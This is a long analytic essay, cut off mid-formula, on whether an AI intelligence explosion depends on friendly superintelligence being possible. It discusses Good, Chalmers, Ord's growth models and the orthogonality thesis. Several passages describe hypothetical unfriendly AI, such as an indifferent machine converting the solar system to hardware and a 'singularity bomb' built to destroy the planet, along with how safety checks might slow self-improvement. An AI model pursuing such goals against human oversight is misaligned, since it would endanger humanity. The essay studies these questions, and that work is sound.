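# Whether a technological singularity requires that friendly superhuman AI be possible

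## The two claims and the kinds of possibility

A technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines become so good at designing machines that their abilities quickly grow far beyond those of people. A friendly AI is a superhuman artificial intelligence whose goals and actions are reliably good for humanity. The two ideas concern different questions, but readers tend to meet them together because writers who predict a singularity often go straight on to discuss friendly AI. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) introduce the singularity and then ask how likely it is and what its consequences will be. A person can hold a firm view on one of those questions and none on the other.

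If nobody could ever build a friendly AI, that might prevent a singularity. People might refuse to develop superhuman AI, or an AI might decline to build a successor that it could not control. The technical problem that makes friendliness impossible might also make self-improvement impossible. But the idea of a machine designing a better machine does not itself include friendliness.

For decades this was a puzzle for futurists, but Conitzer (2026) reports in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that AI companies have now started to pursue recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds a better AI, which then builds a better one still. Conitzer leaves open whether the process would stop at a somewhat better AI or continue until it produced a vastly more capable one. Only the second outcome would count as a singularity.

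### Senses of "singularity"

The word "singularity" has been used loosely, with more than one meaning. The science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) did much to spread the term with his essay *Technological Singularity*. The essay cites the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's memory of a conversation with John von Neumann, who thought that technology was accelerating towards "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Vinge suspected that von Neumann was thinking of ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential to the idea.

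MIRI (2007), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published an essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the usage into three schools:

- Accelerating change. Technology feeds on itself, so change keeps speeding up. In the strong version it follows smooth curves, and forecasters can date future inventions from them. Yudkowsky names Ray Kurzweil as an advocate.
- The event horizon. Minds smarter than ours will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. In the strong version nobody can predict it at all, for the same reason that nobody can call a chess champion's moves without playing at that level. This is Vinge's school.
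- The intelligence explosion. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a loop. In the strong version each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, until physics calls a halt.

The mild versions support one another, but the strong ones conflict. Nobody can consistently predict what 2099 will be like from a smooth curve and also hold that the curve ends in something unpredictable.

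Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, adds a very strict sense of the term, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Suppose a machine needs two years to design a successor that runs twice as fast. The successor does the same job in one year, its own successor in six months, and so on. Infinitely many generations would then fit into 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. Physics forbids this, as Chalmers grants, since energy is finite. But the human brain is unlikely to be near the physical limits, and a rapid rise towards them would still be dramatic.

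From here on, "singularity" means an intelligence explosion that ends in superintelligence, which is the third of Yudkowsky's senses, unless the text names another. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each generation of systems builds a more capable one. A superintelligence is a system far more capable than any human across nearly all intellectual tasks. Chalmers suggests that it should be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The choice of sense matters because the puzzle hardly arises if "singularity" means accelerating change. Technological change could keep accelerating for centuries without any superhuman AI, friendly or otherwise.

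### What makes an AI friendly

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used "Friendly AI" for the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition concerns behaviour, so a friendly AI need not have anything like the human instinct for friendship. Yudkowsky meant it to cover systems that might go far beyond the human level, and ruled out any method that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false. Yudkowsky proposed a working account of good behaviour in which the AI should not cause involuntary pain, death or alteration, and should try to fulfil the requests of sentient beings.

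Any superhuman AI that falls short of this is an unfriendly AI, even if it is indifferent to people rather than hostile. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an indifferent machine told to settle a mathematical conjecture turns the solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process.

The glossary entry for "Singularity" in the same work refers to the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence and doesn't mention that intelligence's values. A neighbouring entry, "Singularity-safed", covers systems in which a sudden jump to superintelligence would not mean automatic catastrophe. The term would be unnecessary if only friendly AIs could make the jump. These entries are evidence only of how the field's early vocabulary treated the two ideas, and that vocabulary could be mistaken.

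### What "requires" means

Oxygen is a necessary condition for fire because there is no fire without it. It is not a sufficient condition, since a room full of air can stand for years without burning. A lit match in dry straw is, on an ordinary day, sufficient for a fire but not necessary, because lightning can also start one.

One view is that a singularity can happen only if friendly superhuman AI is possible. The rival view is that friendly AI would make a singularity safe and useful, but that a singularity could happen even if friendly AI were impossible.

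The two claims can each be true or false, which gives four combinations.

If a singularity happens and friendly AI is possible, things may go well. Vinge's most extravagant hope was that humans would become their own successors and would treat those who stayed unaltered benignly. But friendly AI can be possible without anyone building it, so this combination also includes worlds where a careless project finished first.

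If a singularity happens and friendly AI is impossible, every superintelligence will be unfriendly. Vinge's list of bad outcomes includes human extinction and stranger scenarios. In one, minds of roughly human ability survive only as parts of larger systems, and some of these minds do only signal processing.

Friendly AI could also be possible without a singularity ever occurring. Self-improvement might reach diminishing returns after producing a well-behaved machine only modestly more intelligent than people. A nuclear war might destroy the industry. Or people might choose not to continue even though they could. Chalmers calls anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems a "defeater". War is a situational defeater, whereas a lack of desire to create such systems, or a desire not to, is a motivational defeater. Motivational defeaters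 matter here because the impossibility of friendly AI seems to be an excellent reason to lose the desire to continue.

Finally, there may be no singularity and no possibility of friendly AI. Vinge imagined a world without a singularity, in which the critics of machine minds were right. Hardware would become very powerful, but nobody would manage to automate the design work. Performance curves would level off in the early 2000s, leading to something like a golden age that was also an end of progress. Friendly AI would be impossible in that world because all superhuman AI would be impossible.

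The claim of dependence says that a singularity never occurs in a world where friendly AI is impossible. A single realistic route to such a singularity would refute it. Examples of worlds with neither a singularity nor the possibility of friendly AI do little to support it. In Vinge's levelling-off world, for instance, both fail from a common cause, and neither failure causes the other.

### Four grades of "possible"

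So far "possible" has carried a lot of weight without a definition. It has at least four grades, from weakest to strongest:

1. Possible in principle. Among all the minds that could exist, at least one is both superhuman and good for people.
2. Physically possible. The laws of nature, and the matter and energy to hand, allow such a machine.
3. Buildable. Human beings could make one with knowledge and tools within their reach.
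4. Buildable in time. Human beings could make one before anybody makes, or stumbles upon, an unfriendly one.

Each grade includes the ones above it, but the grades differ, since a friendly superintelligence may be physically possible even if no human team can build it. Yudkowsky conceded something close to this when he wrote that if the system that starts improving itself is stupid enough, perhaps no amount of programming or training could give it structures that last into the superhuman stage. The border is not sharp. Chalmers remarks that a shortage of resources could count either as lacking the capacity to build something or as having the capacity in bad circumstances.

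Friendly AI could be buildable but not buildable in time, because someone might build unfriendly AI first. Yudkowsky reasoned that more computing power lowers the intelligence people need to create AI, but not the intelligence they need to work out a theory of friendliness. When computing power is only adequate, a project loses little by being careful, since Yudkowsky expected friendliness to take at least ten times fewer programmer-hours than the rest of the AI. When there is a great surplus of computing power, crude methods such as simulated evolution work as well as intelligent design, so friendliness takes most of the effort and a project that skips it finishes first. With even more computing power, somebody may create AI by accident. Yudkowsky thought humanity might survive a race between ten leading projects, "but not a hundred".

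Those figures are guesses from 2001 and are not reliable, but the argument's structure does not depend on them. Friendly AI could be well within human ability and still never arrive first.

The answer can depend on which kind of possibility is meant. Suppose it means "buildable in time". If an unfriendly AI arrives first and improves itself into a superintelligence, a singularity happens even though the condition has failed. A singularity therefore cannot require friendly AI to be possible in this sense, unless something prevents unfriendly AIs from undergoing an intelligence explosion at all. Suppose instead that it means "possible in principle". If the orthogonality thesis is right, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a friendly superintelligence could presumably exist wherever any superintelligence could. Every singularity would then meet the condition.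 A singularity would "require" friendly AI to be possible only in a bare logical sense, because the requirement would never prevent one.

The current dispute is mostly about possibility in the sense of "buildable". People might be able to build a superintelligence but unable to make it friendly. Whether a singularity followed would then depend partly on whether anything stopped them or the machine. The claim that friendly AI is impossible is therefore not enough on its own to support a conclusion about the singularity.

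### Friendliness and successor alignment

Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its maker intends. The maker is usually a person, but in recursive self-improvement it is another AI, which has to get its improved version or successor to keep the same goals. We will call this problem successor alignment. An AI faces it whether its goals are good or bad.

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2017) models the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Gans says that an agent who switches on an AI has a control problem when three conditions all hold: their interests differ, the AI is stronger than the agent, and the AI wants more resources than the combined holdings of the agent and everyone no stronger than the agent. The agent need not be human, and Gans also applies the conditions to an AI that is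 considering switching on another AI.

A paperclip-making AI that passes its goal intact to a more intelligent successor has solved successor alignment without helping people, whereas a friendly AI whose successor drifts away from friendliness has failed to solve it. Yudkowsky's notion of friendliness covers both problems, because it requires good behaviour to survive drastic changes in the AI's intelligence and design. "Friendly AI is impossible" is therefore easy to read as one claim, though it could mean either that an AI can't be made to benefit people or that it can't pass its goals intact to its successors.

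Friendly AI might be impossible because nobody can say precisely enough what is good for people. A paperclip-making AI could still improve itself, since its goal is easy to specify and doesn't require solving ethics. Friendly AI might instead be impossible because no goal survives repeated redesign, in which case the paperclip-maker would lose its goal too. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different final goals to want the same means, such as resources and survival. It gives an AI a reason to become more intelligent, because intelligence helps with nearly any goal, but an AI that lost its goal in the process would have gained nothing by its own standards. If the impossibility of friendly AI can hold back a singularity by giving AIs a reason not to improve themselves, it is probably this second kind of impossibility that would do so.

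### Good's proviso

Most of this discussion draws on a passage by the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good's argument depends only on the machine's ability and includes no condition about its goals.

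The condition comes in Good's next sentence, which makes a different claim. It says that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The proviso qualifies "need", because people can leave inventing to the machine only if it is docile. If it is not, they still urgently need to invent at least a way to control it, but on Good's reasoning the explosion happens anyway.

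The surrounding text fits this reading. Good mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He dismisses this difficulty because the machine could gradually improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment. He then cites an earlier estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth 100,000 million pounds to the world, and says that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth far more, "although the sign is uncertain". Good was sure that the explosion would happen, but not whether it would be a benefit or a disaster.

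Later authors have often cut the proviso. Chalmers, Gans and MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* all quote the passage but end the sentence at "need ever make". Vinge quotes the whole sentence, and Gizmodo has published a complaint about how often the second half is left out. The cut does no harm to Chalmers's purpose, since an argument that an explosion will occur needs only the part about designing machines. It is odder in Gans, whose subject is control. The proviso is the only place in the passage where Good connects control with anything, so readers of the shortened version cannot see that he connects it to human benefit and not to the explosion.

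Good also left out the docility condition when he repeated his claim in the conclusions of the 1965 paper. There he wrote that the machine will be the last invention people need make "since it will lead to an 'intelligence explosion'".

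## What an intelligence explosion needs

Good got from an ultraintelligent machine to an explosion in a single step. Chalmers breaks that step up, so that anyone who doubts the conclusion has to point to the place where the argument fails. In this version "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" a system more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" a superintelligence. The premises are:

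1. AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters", and so does the conclusion that AI++ will exist before too long. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, and he regards both periods as conservative.

### The premises and the AI's values

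The main argument for premise 1 is that the brain is a machine, so if people learn to copy its workings closely enough in a computer, the copy will behave as intelligently as the original. A second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some foresight, should be able to produce it too. Chalmers measures intelligence purely by behaviour here, so it doesn't matter whether the machine is conscious or truly understands anything.

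Premise 2 depends on how AI is created, because improving some methods of making intelligence would not produce greater intelligence. Human parents produce human-level intelligence, but getting better at reproduction would not give them geniuses. Likewise, copying a brain more faithfully would not make the copy smarter than the original. Machine learning looks more promising, because people can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer, which would probably take a human-level system past the human level.

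Premise 3 draws on Good's reasoning. Let δ be the gap in intelligence between the first AI+ and whoever made it. If every system in the line can build a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, then enough generations will reach superintelligence. This argument relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings proportionately more ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis needn't hold for every kind of mind or continue indefinitely, since a hundred generations within one family of designs might be enough.

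None of the three premises concerns the systems' goals. An emulated human would probably keep human values, but emulation is only one route to AI, and the argument works without it. In a footnote, Chalmers imagines a "singularity bomb", an AI+ whose highest goal is to destroy the planet and, until it succeeds, to create ever more intelligent systems with the same goal. All three premises could be true even if the first AI+ were a singularity bomb.

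Some critics deny that "intelligence" names a single measurable thing, so Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on that idea. It needs a capacity G, plausibly programming ability, that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more G are proportionately better at making systems with G. It also needs a capacity H that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, which rises when G rises far enough. Finally, somebody has to use these capacities. Chalmers summarizes the argument as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity".

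"Correlation" only determines which other capacities increase during the explosion, so it doesn't make goodness a requirement. The capacities that Chalmers lists as worth caring about include bringing about world peace as well as building weapons. But if scientific ability rises with programming ability and peacemaking doesn't, the result is an explosion in science with no more peace than before.

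That leaves manifestation, which a motivational defeater would prevent. Only here in the argument can values affect whether the explosion occurs. AI+ systems might be disinclined to build successors, or people might stop the work first, and Chalmers considers defeaters of this kind the most likely. But the explosion needs only a motive to build more intelligent systems, even a bad one. A single AI+ that greatly valued making its successors could be enough if it came first, though other AI+ systems might stop a later one. The singularity bomb has the required motive, and so might a machine that seeks intelligence only as a means to making paperclips.

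### The growth equation

Premise 3 predicts that capability will keep rising, but leaves open the shape of the curve. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that economists often use for this purpose. Let A be some measure of an AI's capability. Then

dA/dt = kA^r

where k sets the pace and r sets how strongly present capability feeds into further improvement. A little calculus shows what r does. The time A needs to double is proportional to A^(1−r), so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before it.

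If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. With r = ½, each takes about 1.4 times as long, and A keeps growing roughly as the square of time, which is slower than exponential growth. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter. With r = 2, each takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into a finite time, and the curve has a vertical asymptote at the date when A would become infinite.

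Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe the same three regimes as fizzling out, a knife-edge and self-sustaining acceleration. They also use the regimes to correct Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. An explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some input that the machines cannot supply becomes a bottleneck.

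The equation has no term for the AI's goals. A machine that devoted part of its effort to keeping its successor loyal would have less left for making the successor more capable, which would lower k. If every generation devoted the same fraction of its effort to loyalty, r would not change.

Nobody should take the asymptote literally. In 1960 von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population, and it predicted an infinite population by 2026. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) cites this as a warning, since demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion. Ord replies, in effect, that a curve with an asymptote can still be the best description of a process over a wide, even enormous, range of capability, until factors outside the model become dominant.

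### Generation time

Ord mainly objects that the equation treats improvement as continuous. A real AI has to finish building its successor before the successor can start work. Pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data, takes months, and designing a new chip-making process can take decades. Ord calls the time for one cycle of improvement the generation time, and it matters more than the size of the improvement.

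Suppose each generation of AI takes a year to produce the next. Only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount to capability, A, so A can't become infinite by any date, however large the gains are. For example, if A grows continuously at a rate of A², it has an asymptote, meaning it becomes infinite at a finite date. If each generation adds A² in a yearly step instead, A stays finite but grows doubly exponentially, which means the exponent itself grows exponentially.

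Ord proves the general result, called the Singularity Theorem. Write T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on for the successive generation times. A has a vertical asymptote if and only if two things hold:

- The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, so that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time.
- A grows without bound as the generations pass.

An asymptote requires that the generation times have a finite sum and that A grow without limit, and neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. The shrinking generation time drives the asymptote. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the sum is infinite, and there is no asymptote even if each generation multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, the sum is finite, and adding only 1/n to A each time is enough to produce one.

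Even with a fixed generation time, growth is faster than exponential whenever the gain per generation grows more than in proportion to A. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero, because the loops a machine can run in seconds, such as rewriting the software around a fixed model, cover only a small part of what makes AI better. Ord therefore finds it plausible that progress would first speed up as AI takes over the work from people, then settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off. Progress could be dangerous without an asymptote. If AI research ran ten times faster, the world would have to absorb a decade of progress every year.

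### What a safety check does to the curve

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, made an early attempt to put dates on progress towards self-improving machines. The model behind the four-year series described earlier is also Solomonoff's. It starts from Moore's law, under which computing power doubles about every two years. Suppose AIs do all the research that keeps this going. When computers double in speed, so do the AI researchers, and the next doubling takes half as long. The doublings then take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, and their total approaches a limit of 4 years.

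Suppose that someone, human or machine, requires a six-month safety check before each new generation starts work. Ord mentions enforced pauses as one possible restriction on self-improvement but does not apply the theorem to them, so this is an inference from Ord's result. The generation times become 2.5 years, 1.5 years, 1 year, 9 months and so on, never falling below six months. Their sum is therefore infinite and the asymptote disappears, though the rest of the curve changes much less.

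| Doublings | Speed compared with the start | Years at a steady two per doubling | Years in Solomonoff's model | Years with six-month checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 8 times | 6 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 5 | 32 times | 10 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 20 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 40 | 4.0 | 14.0 |

Ten doublings take about nine years with the checks, about four without them, and twenty at the old human pace. After that, each further doubling takes little more than six months. Progress settles into exponential growth because each generation only doubles its predecessor's speed. If the gain per generation also kept growing, progress would be faster than exponential despite the checks.

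A safety requirement can rule out a singularity in the strict mathematical sense without ruling out an intelligence explosion. If careful AIs had to verify each successor, the time this took would prevent an asymptote, but it would prevent the explosion only if the checks got longer as the systems became more capable, or if no successor could ever pass. If the first check took six months and each later one took twice as long as the last, ten checks alone would take over 500 years. For the claim that a singularity requires friendly AI, it therefore matters a great deal whether aligning successors is impossible or merely slow.

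The example also makes the model look better than it is. Sustaining Moore's law has taken ever more researchers and money, and a line of machines that doubled in speed every six months for a decade would need factories that could build each new generation that quickly.

### What could stop an explosion whatever its values

Such difficulties are unrelated to goals. If one of them is severe enough, people could know exactly how to build a friendly superhuman AI and still never see a singularity, so the possibility of friendly AI is not sufficient for one either.

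Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles by the part of the argument they would break. Structural obstacles prevent self-amplification, correlation obstacles prevent the capacities that people care about from rising with the self-amplifying one, and manifestation obstacles are the defeaters. One possible structural obstacle is that human intelligence is already near the upper limit, though it would be surprising if evolution had just happened to arrive there. Another is that humans might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, an objection that the case for the first two premises is meant to answer. Of the structural obstacles, Chalmers takes diminishing returns most seriously. If a 10 per cent gain in intelligence led to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, intelligence would level off about 21 per cent above its starting point, however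 many generations followed.

Chalmers argues against this by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. A fairly small difference in design ability was enough for Turing to design a computer where an average person would have produced nothing important. Thorstad considers this very weak support for a thesis about long chains of machines. It is one observation, from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also concerns design ability, which isn't the same as intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. This criticism seems right. Chalmers had already conceded, in a later reply to critics, that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis. He falls back there on speed and numbers, arguing that a being that did in one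 second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses did in five years would be far beyond humanity even if its algorithms were no better.

Thorstad begins his positive case by arguing that sustained growth over several orders of magnitude is an extraordinary prediction and needs extraordinary evidence. The history of research is evidence against such growth, because good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad thinks replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't help, because the easy answers have already been found.

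That last point is true but doesn't settle the matter, because machines can also multiply the number of researchers. Ord sets out the algebra. In a standard model of research,

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

where L is the amount of research labour and δ its productivity. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. With a fixed human workforce the exponent on A is below 1 and growth fizzles out. But if AIs do the research, L is the available computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the AIs, and that efficiency is A. The exponent becomes 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 whenever λ is greater than β. Ideas can get harder to find for ever and growth can still accelerate, so long as the supply of researchers grows quickly enough to compensate. As Ord points out, this is a model of efficiency and leaves out any gains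 in intelligence.

An intelligence explosion driven by software alone needs two kinds of returns to be above 1. Efficiency returns measure how fast research increases the labour that AIs get out of a given stock of computers, and capability returns measure how fast it removes the bottleneck of tasks that only humans can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimated both from recent AI progress, holding computing hardware and human labour fixed. The estimate for capability is 3.45, well above 1, but the estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations.

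Cunningham and colleagues reach a somewhat lower estimate. By their rough calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point that models gain on a standard capability index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Since the launch of coding agents, the gain per point has been about 9 per cent, though it has been rising. Ord would add that no measurement of returns over a limited range can settle the question without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve. The evidence leaves an explosion possible but doesn't justify Good's "unquestionably".

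Thorstad's next reason for doubt is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can run faster and the rest can't, the whole can become at most ten times faster. Tadepalli's capability estimate is a partial answer, because the share of research that AI can't do has been shrinking fast. But the model leaves out the computing power that laboratories need for experiments and for training new systems, and Cunningham and colleagues list computing power for both among the things that might run short.

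Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance, for example in the Elo ratings that rank chess programs. This seems the weakest of the objections. Ord explains that Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same progress looks exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible measure showing consistent exponential growth. One candidate now is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. Tadepalli reports that this length has doubled every four to seven months, but Ord warns that even an infinite score would only mean perfect reliability on a fairly narrow range of work.

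Tom Davidson and a co-author reply to Thorstad differently in *rebooting the singularity*. They separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and hold that the weak version escapes much of the criticism while being nearly as worrying for safety. The discussion below their summary was about whether twice the computing power really provides twice the researchers. The co-author argued that copies of one brilliant engineer would compare well with ordinary hiring, in which each new recruit comes from further down a limited pool of talent. A commenter answered that a company staffed entirely by copies would have all of that engineer's blind spots. Neither side offered data on how thousands of copies work together.

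In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) argues against the loop on informational grounds. He uses Nick Bostrom's formula, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential, which is the case r = 1 above. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is only linear and there is no explosion.

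Benthall then gives a reason to expect rising recalcitrance. Intelligence requires prediction, and a machine that predicts by updating its beliefs on evidence can calculate more accurately only until it makes no errors, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It can't intelligently choose better starting assumptions without evidence. To improve further, it needs more data from the world. Benthall doesn't regard this as decisive against an explosion, and the argument is strongest against a machine that tries to improve itself without new data from the world. A machine that designs a successor can build what it has learned into the successor's starting assumptions. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, more capable AI also earns money that pays for more chips and data, which produce still more capable AI. The speed of that loop depends on how quickly factories and experiments can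 run, whether the AI is friendly or not.

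## Whether a possible superintelligence implies a possible friendly one

One argument makes a singularity depend on friendly AI as a matter of logic, without any appeal to what people or machines would want. It starts from the orthogonality thesis:

1. If a superintelligence is possible, then a superintelligence with almost any final goal is possible.
2. At least one of those goals would make a superintelligence friendly.
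3. So if a superintelligence is possible, a friendly superintelligence is possible.

If the possibility of superintelligence implies the possibility of a friendly one, then no superintelligence is possible unless a friendly one is. An intelligence explosion could then end in superintelligence only if a friendly one were possible, and the claim that a singularity depends on that possibility would be true.

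But the argument doesn't support the expectation that the impossibility of friendly AI will hold a singularity back. Suppose a novelist publishes a million-word tragedy. It follows that a million-word novel with a happy ending is possible, because the novelist could have written a different last chapter. It also follows that if happy novels of that length were impossible, the tragedy couldn't exist either. But the possibility of a happy ending didn't help get the tragedy written. Similarly, an AI singularity would imply that friendly AI is possible, but that possibility wouldn't have helped cause the singularity.

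The conclusion also concerns only possibility in principle, the weakest of the four grades. In a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the paper that set out the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom warns that a logically possible combination of goal and intelligence may be hard to build. He also expects an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi forever, to be easier to create than one with human-like values.

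### Can almost any goal go with superintelligence?

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. The main reason to think that ability and goals vary separately is that a search for effective plans can serve any purpose. He pictures them as two axes at right angles (hence "orthogonal"), with each point on the graph representing a possible agent.

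Not every level of intelligence can be combined with every goal. A very unintelligent system might have no room for a very complicated goal, and a brilliant mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay brilliant for long. Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, and excludes two kinds of goal. The first kind refers to the agent's own intelligence, either directly, like the desire to be stupid, or indirectly, like a desire to impress people who would prefer the agent to be less capable. The second kind is too complex for an agent to function with, such as a goal that would take five planets' worth of material to describe or twenty years to consult.

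These exceptions matter because "almost any goal" might not include friendly ones. Complexity is unlikely to exclude them, since kind people exist and whatever makes them kind fits in a human brain. The exception for goals that refer to intelligence is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky's 2001 account of good behaviour included trying to fulfil people's requests, and people might request a less intelligent machine. An AI that complied would no longer be a superintelligence. But this rules out a friendly superintelligence only if people would actually make that request.

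Armstrong defends the rest of the thesis in stages, separating whether an agent can exist from whether people could build it. The theoretical stage uses AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that chooses whatever actions maximise a reward signal. AIXI can be defined for any reward signal, and any measurable goal can supply one. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines a designer with AIXI's impossible resources who wants some goal G achieved in our universe. This designer creates the best agent for G that our universe's matter and computing power allow. If the designer could succeed, an efficient agent with goal G is physically possible, even though the designer isn't.

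Anyone who denies this must hold that a human society with a million years, huge resources and every incentive to design an efficient agent with goal G would still fail, and that no training or evolution could produce one either. This is very hard to believe when G is something like human welfare. Armstrong also counts a society as an agent, so a rich society devoted to its members' welfare would already be an agent with that goal.

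Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for machines that people could build, but gives several reasons to believe it. If engineers can build human-level AI, they could probably give it most of the goals that humans have had, by copying a brain if necessary. To extend the argument to superintelligence, Armstrong supposes that people can also build an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. A human-level AI with goal G, connected to the Oracle, could ask what each available action would lead to and take the one that best serves G. Together, the two systems would amount to a superintelligence with goal G.

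A committee of decent people could take the human-level AI's place, and together the committee and the Oracle would be a friendly superintelligence. This is a good argument if the Oracle is a realistic machine, but its weak point is the committee, whose members have to ask the right questions and recognise a good future from a description. Even an accurate answer can omit the detail that would have changed their minds. Several of Armstrong's other methods work for goals that are easy to measure, but human welfare is hard to measure. Armstrong makes a strong case that friendly superintelligence is physically possible, but only a suggestive case that humans could build it.

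### Would enough intelligence bring morality with it?

The main rival to orthogonality is the view that a sufficiently intelligent mind will work out what is right and do it. Chalmers connects the dispute to David Hume, who thought that a perfectly rational being could value anything, and Immanuel Kant, who thought that some values are more rational than others and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right and rationality grows with intelligence, an intelligence explosion should bring a "morality explosion", and the resulting superintelligences would be supermoral and presumably benign.

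On this view the first premise of the logical argument is false, since a superintelligence can't have wicked goals. The conclusion still holds, because if every superintelligence is friendly, then a possible superintelligence implies a possible friendly one. Hume's and Kant's views both lead to this conclusion, and the only way to avoid it is to hold that friendly goals in particular are ones no superintelligence can have. Armstrong uses "incompleteness" for the general claim that large categories of goals are impossible for a superintelligence, and finds it more plausible than convergence on a single morality. But anyone using it to reject the conclusion would also need a reason to think friendliness is in one of those categories.

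Chalmers leans towards Hume without being certain. A machine could be extremely intelligent without being rational in Kant's sense, because intelligence may not require rationality or because Kant's notion of rationality may already include morality. Bostrom similarly replies that even if there are moral facts that motivate anybody who fully understands them, a machine might plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to understand them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and so prefers agony on a future Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. This preference may be irrational, but it needn't stop the man from being very good at getting what he wants.

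A forum post, *the domain of orthogonality*, objects that Bostrom makes this look too easy, because moral truths would rule out a large part of the graph if they do motivate by themselves. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a related objection, that the usual case for AI risk uses a general notion of intelligence to predict superintelligence and a merely instrumental one to defend orthogonality. Haggstrom (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the usual case survives a careful analysis of the concepts. The instrumental notion seems to be enough for an intelligence explosion, which needs only machines that are good at designing machines. A critic would have to show that nobody can become good enough at engineering without also coming to understand and care about moral truth.

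Armstrong points out that such a critic must explain why superintelligences would become moral even when a designer with an immoral goal knows of this tendency and uses every available trick to prevent it. This would have to happen every time, even if the designer were itself an AI. It is also unclear why goals that depart from their designers' intentions should all converge, since errors could just as easily make them diverge. Armstrong repeats an online commenter's question about how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry.

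### Yudkowsky's change of mind

The best-known convert from moral convergence is Yudkowsky, whose early writings urged people to build a superintelligence as soon as possible because it would know what was right. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, an essay that Yudkowsky wrote years later, reconstructs the argument as it stood in 1997. Let p be the probability that life has a meaning, and suppose that if it has none, every outcome has a value of zero. Then the expected value of an action a is

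p × V(a) + (1 − p) × 0

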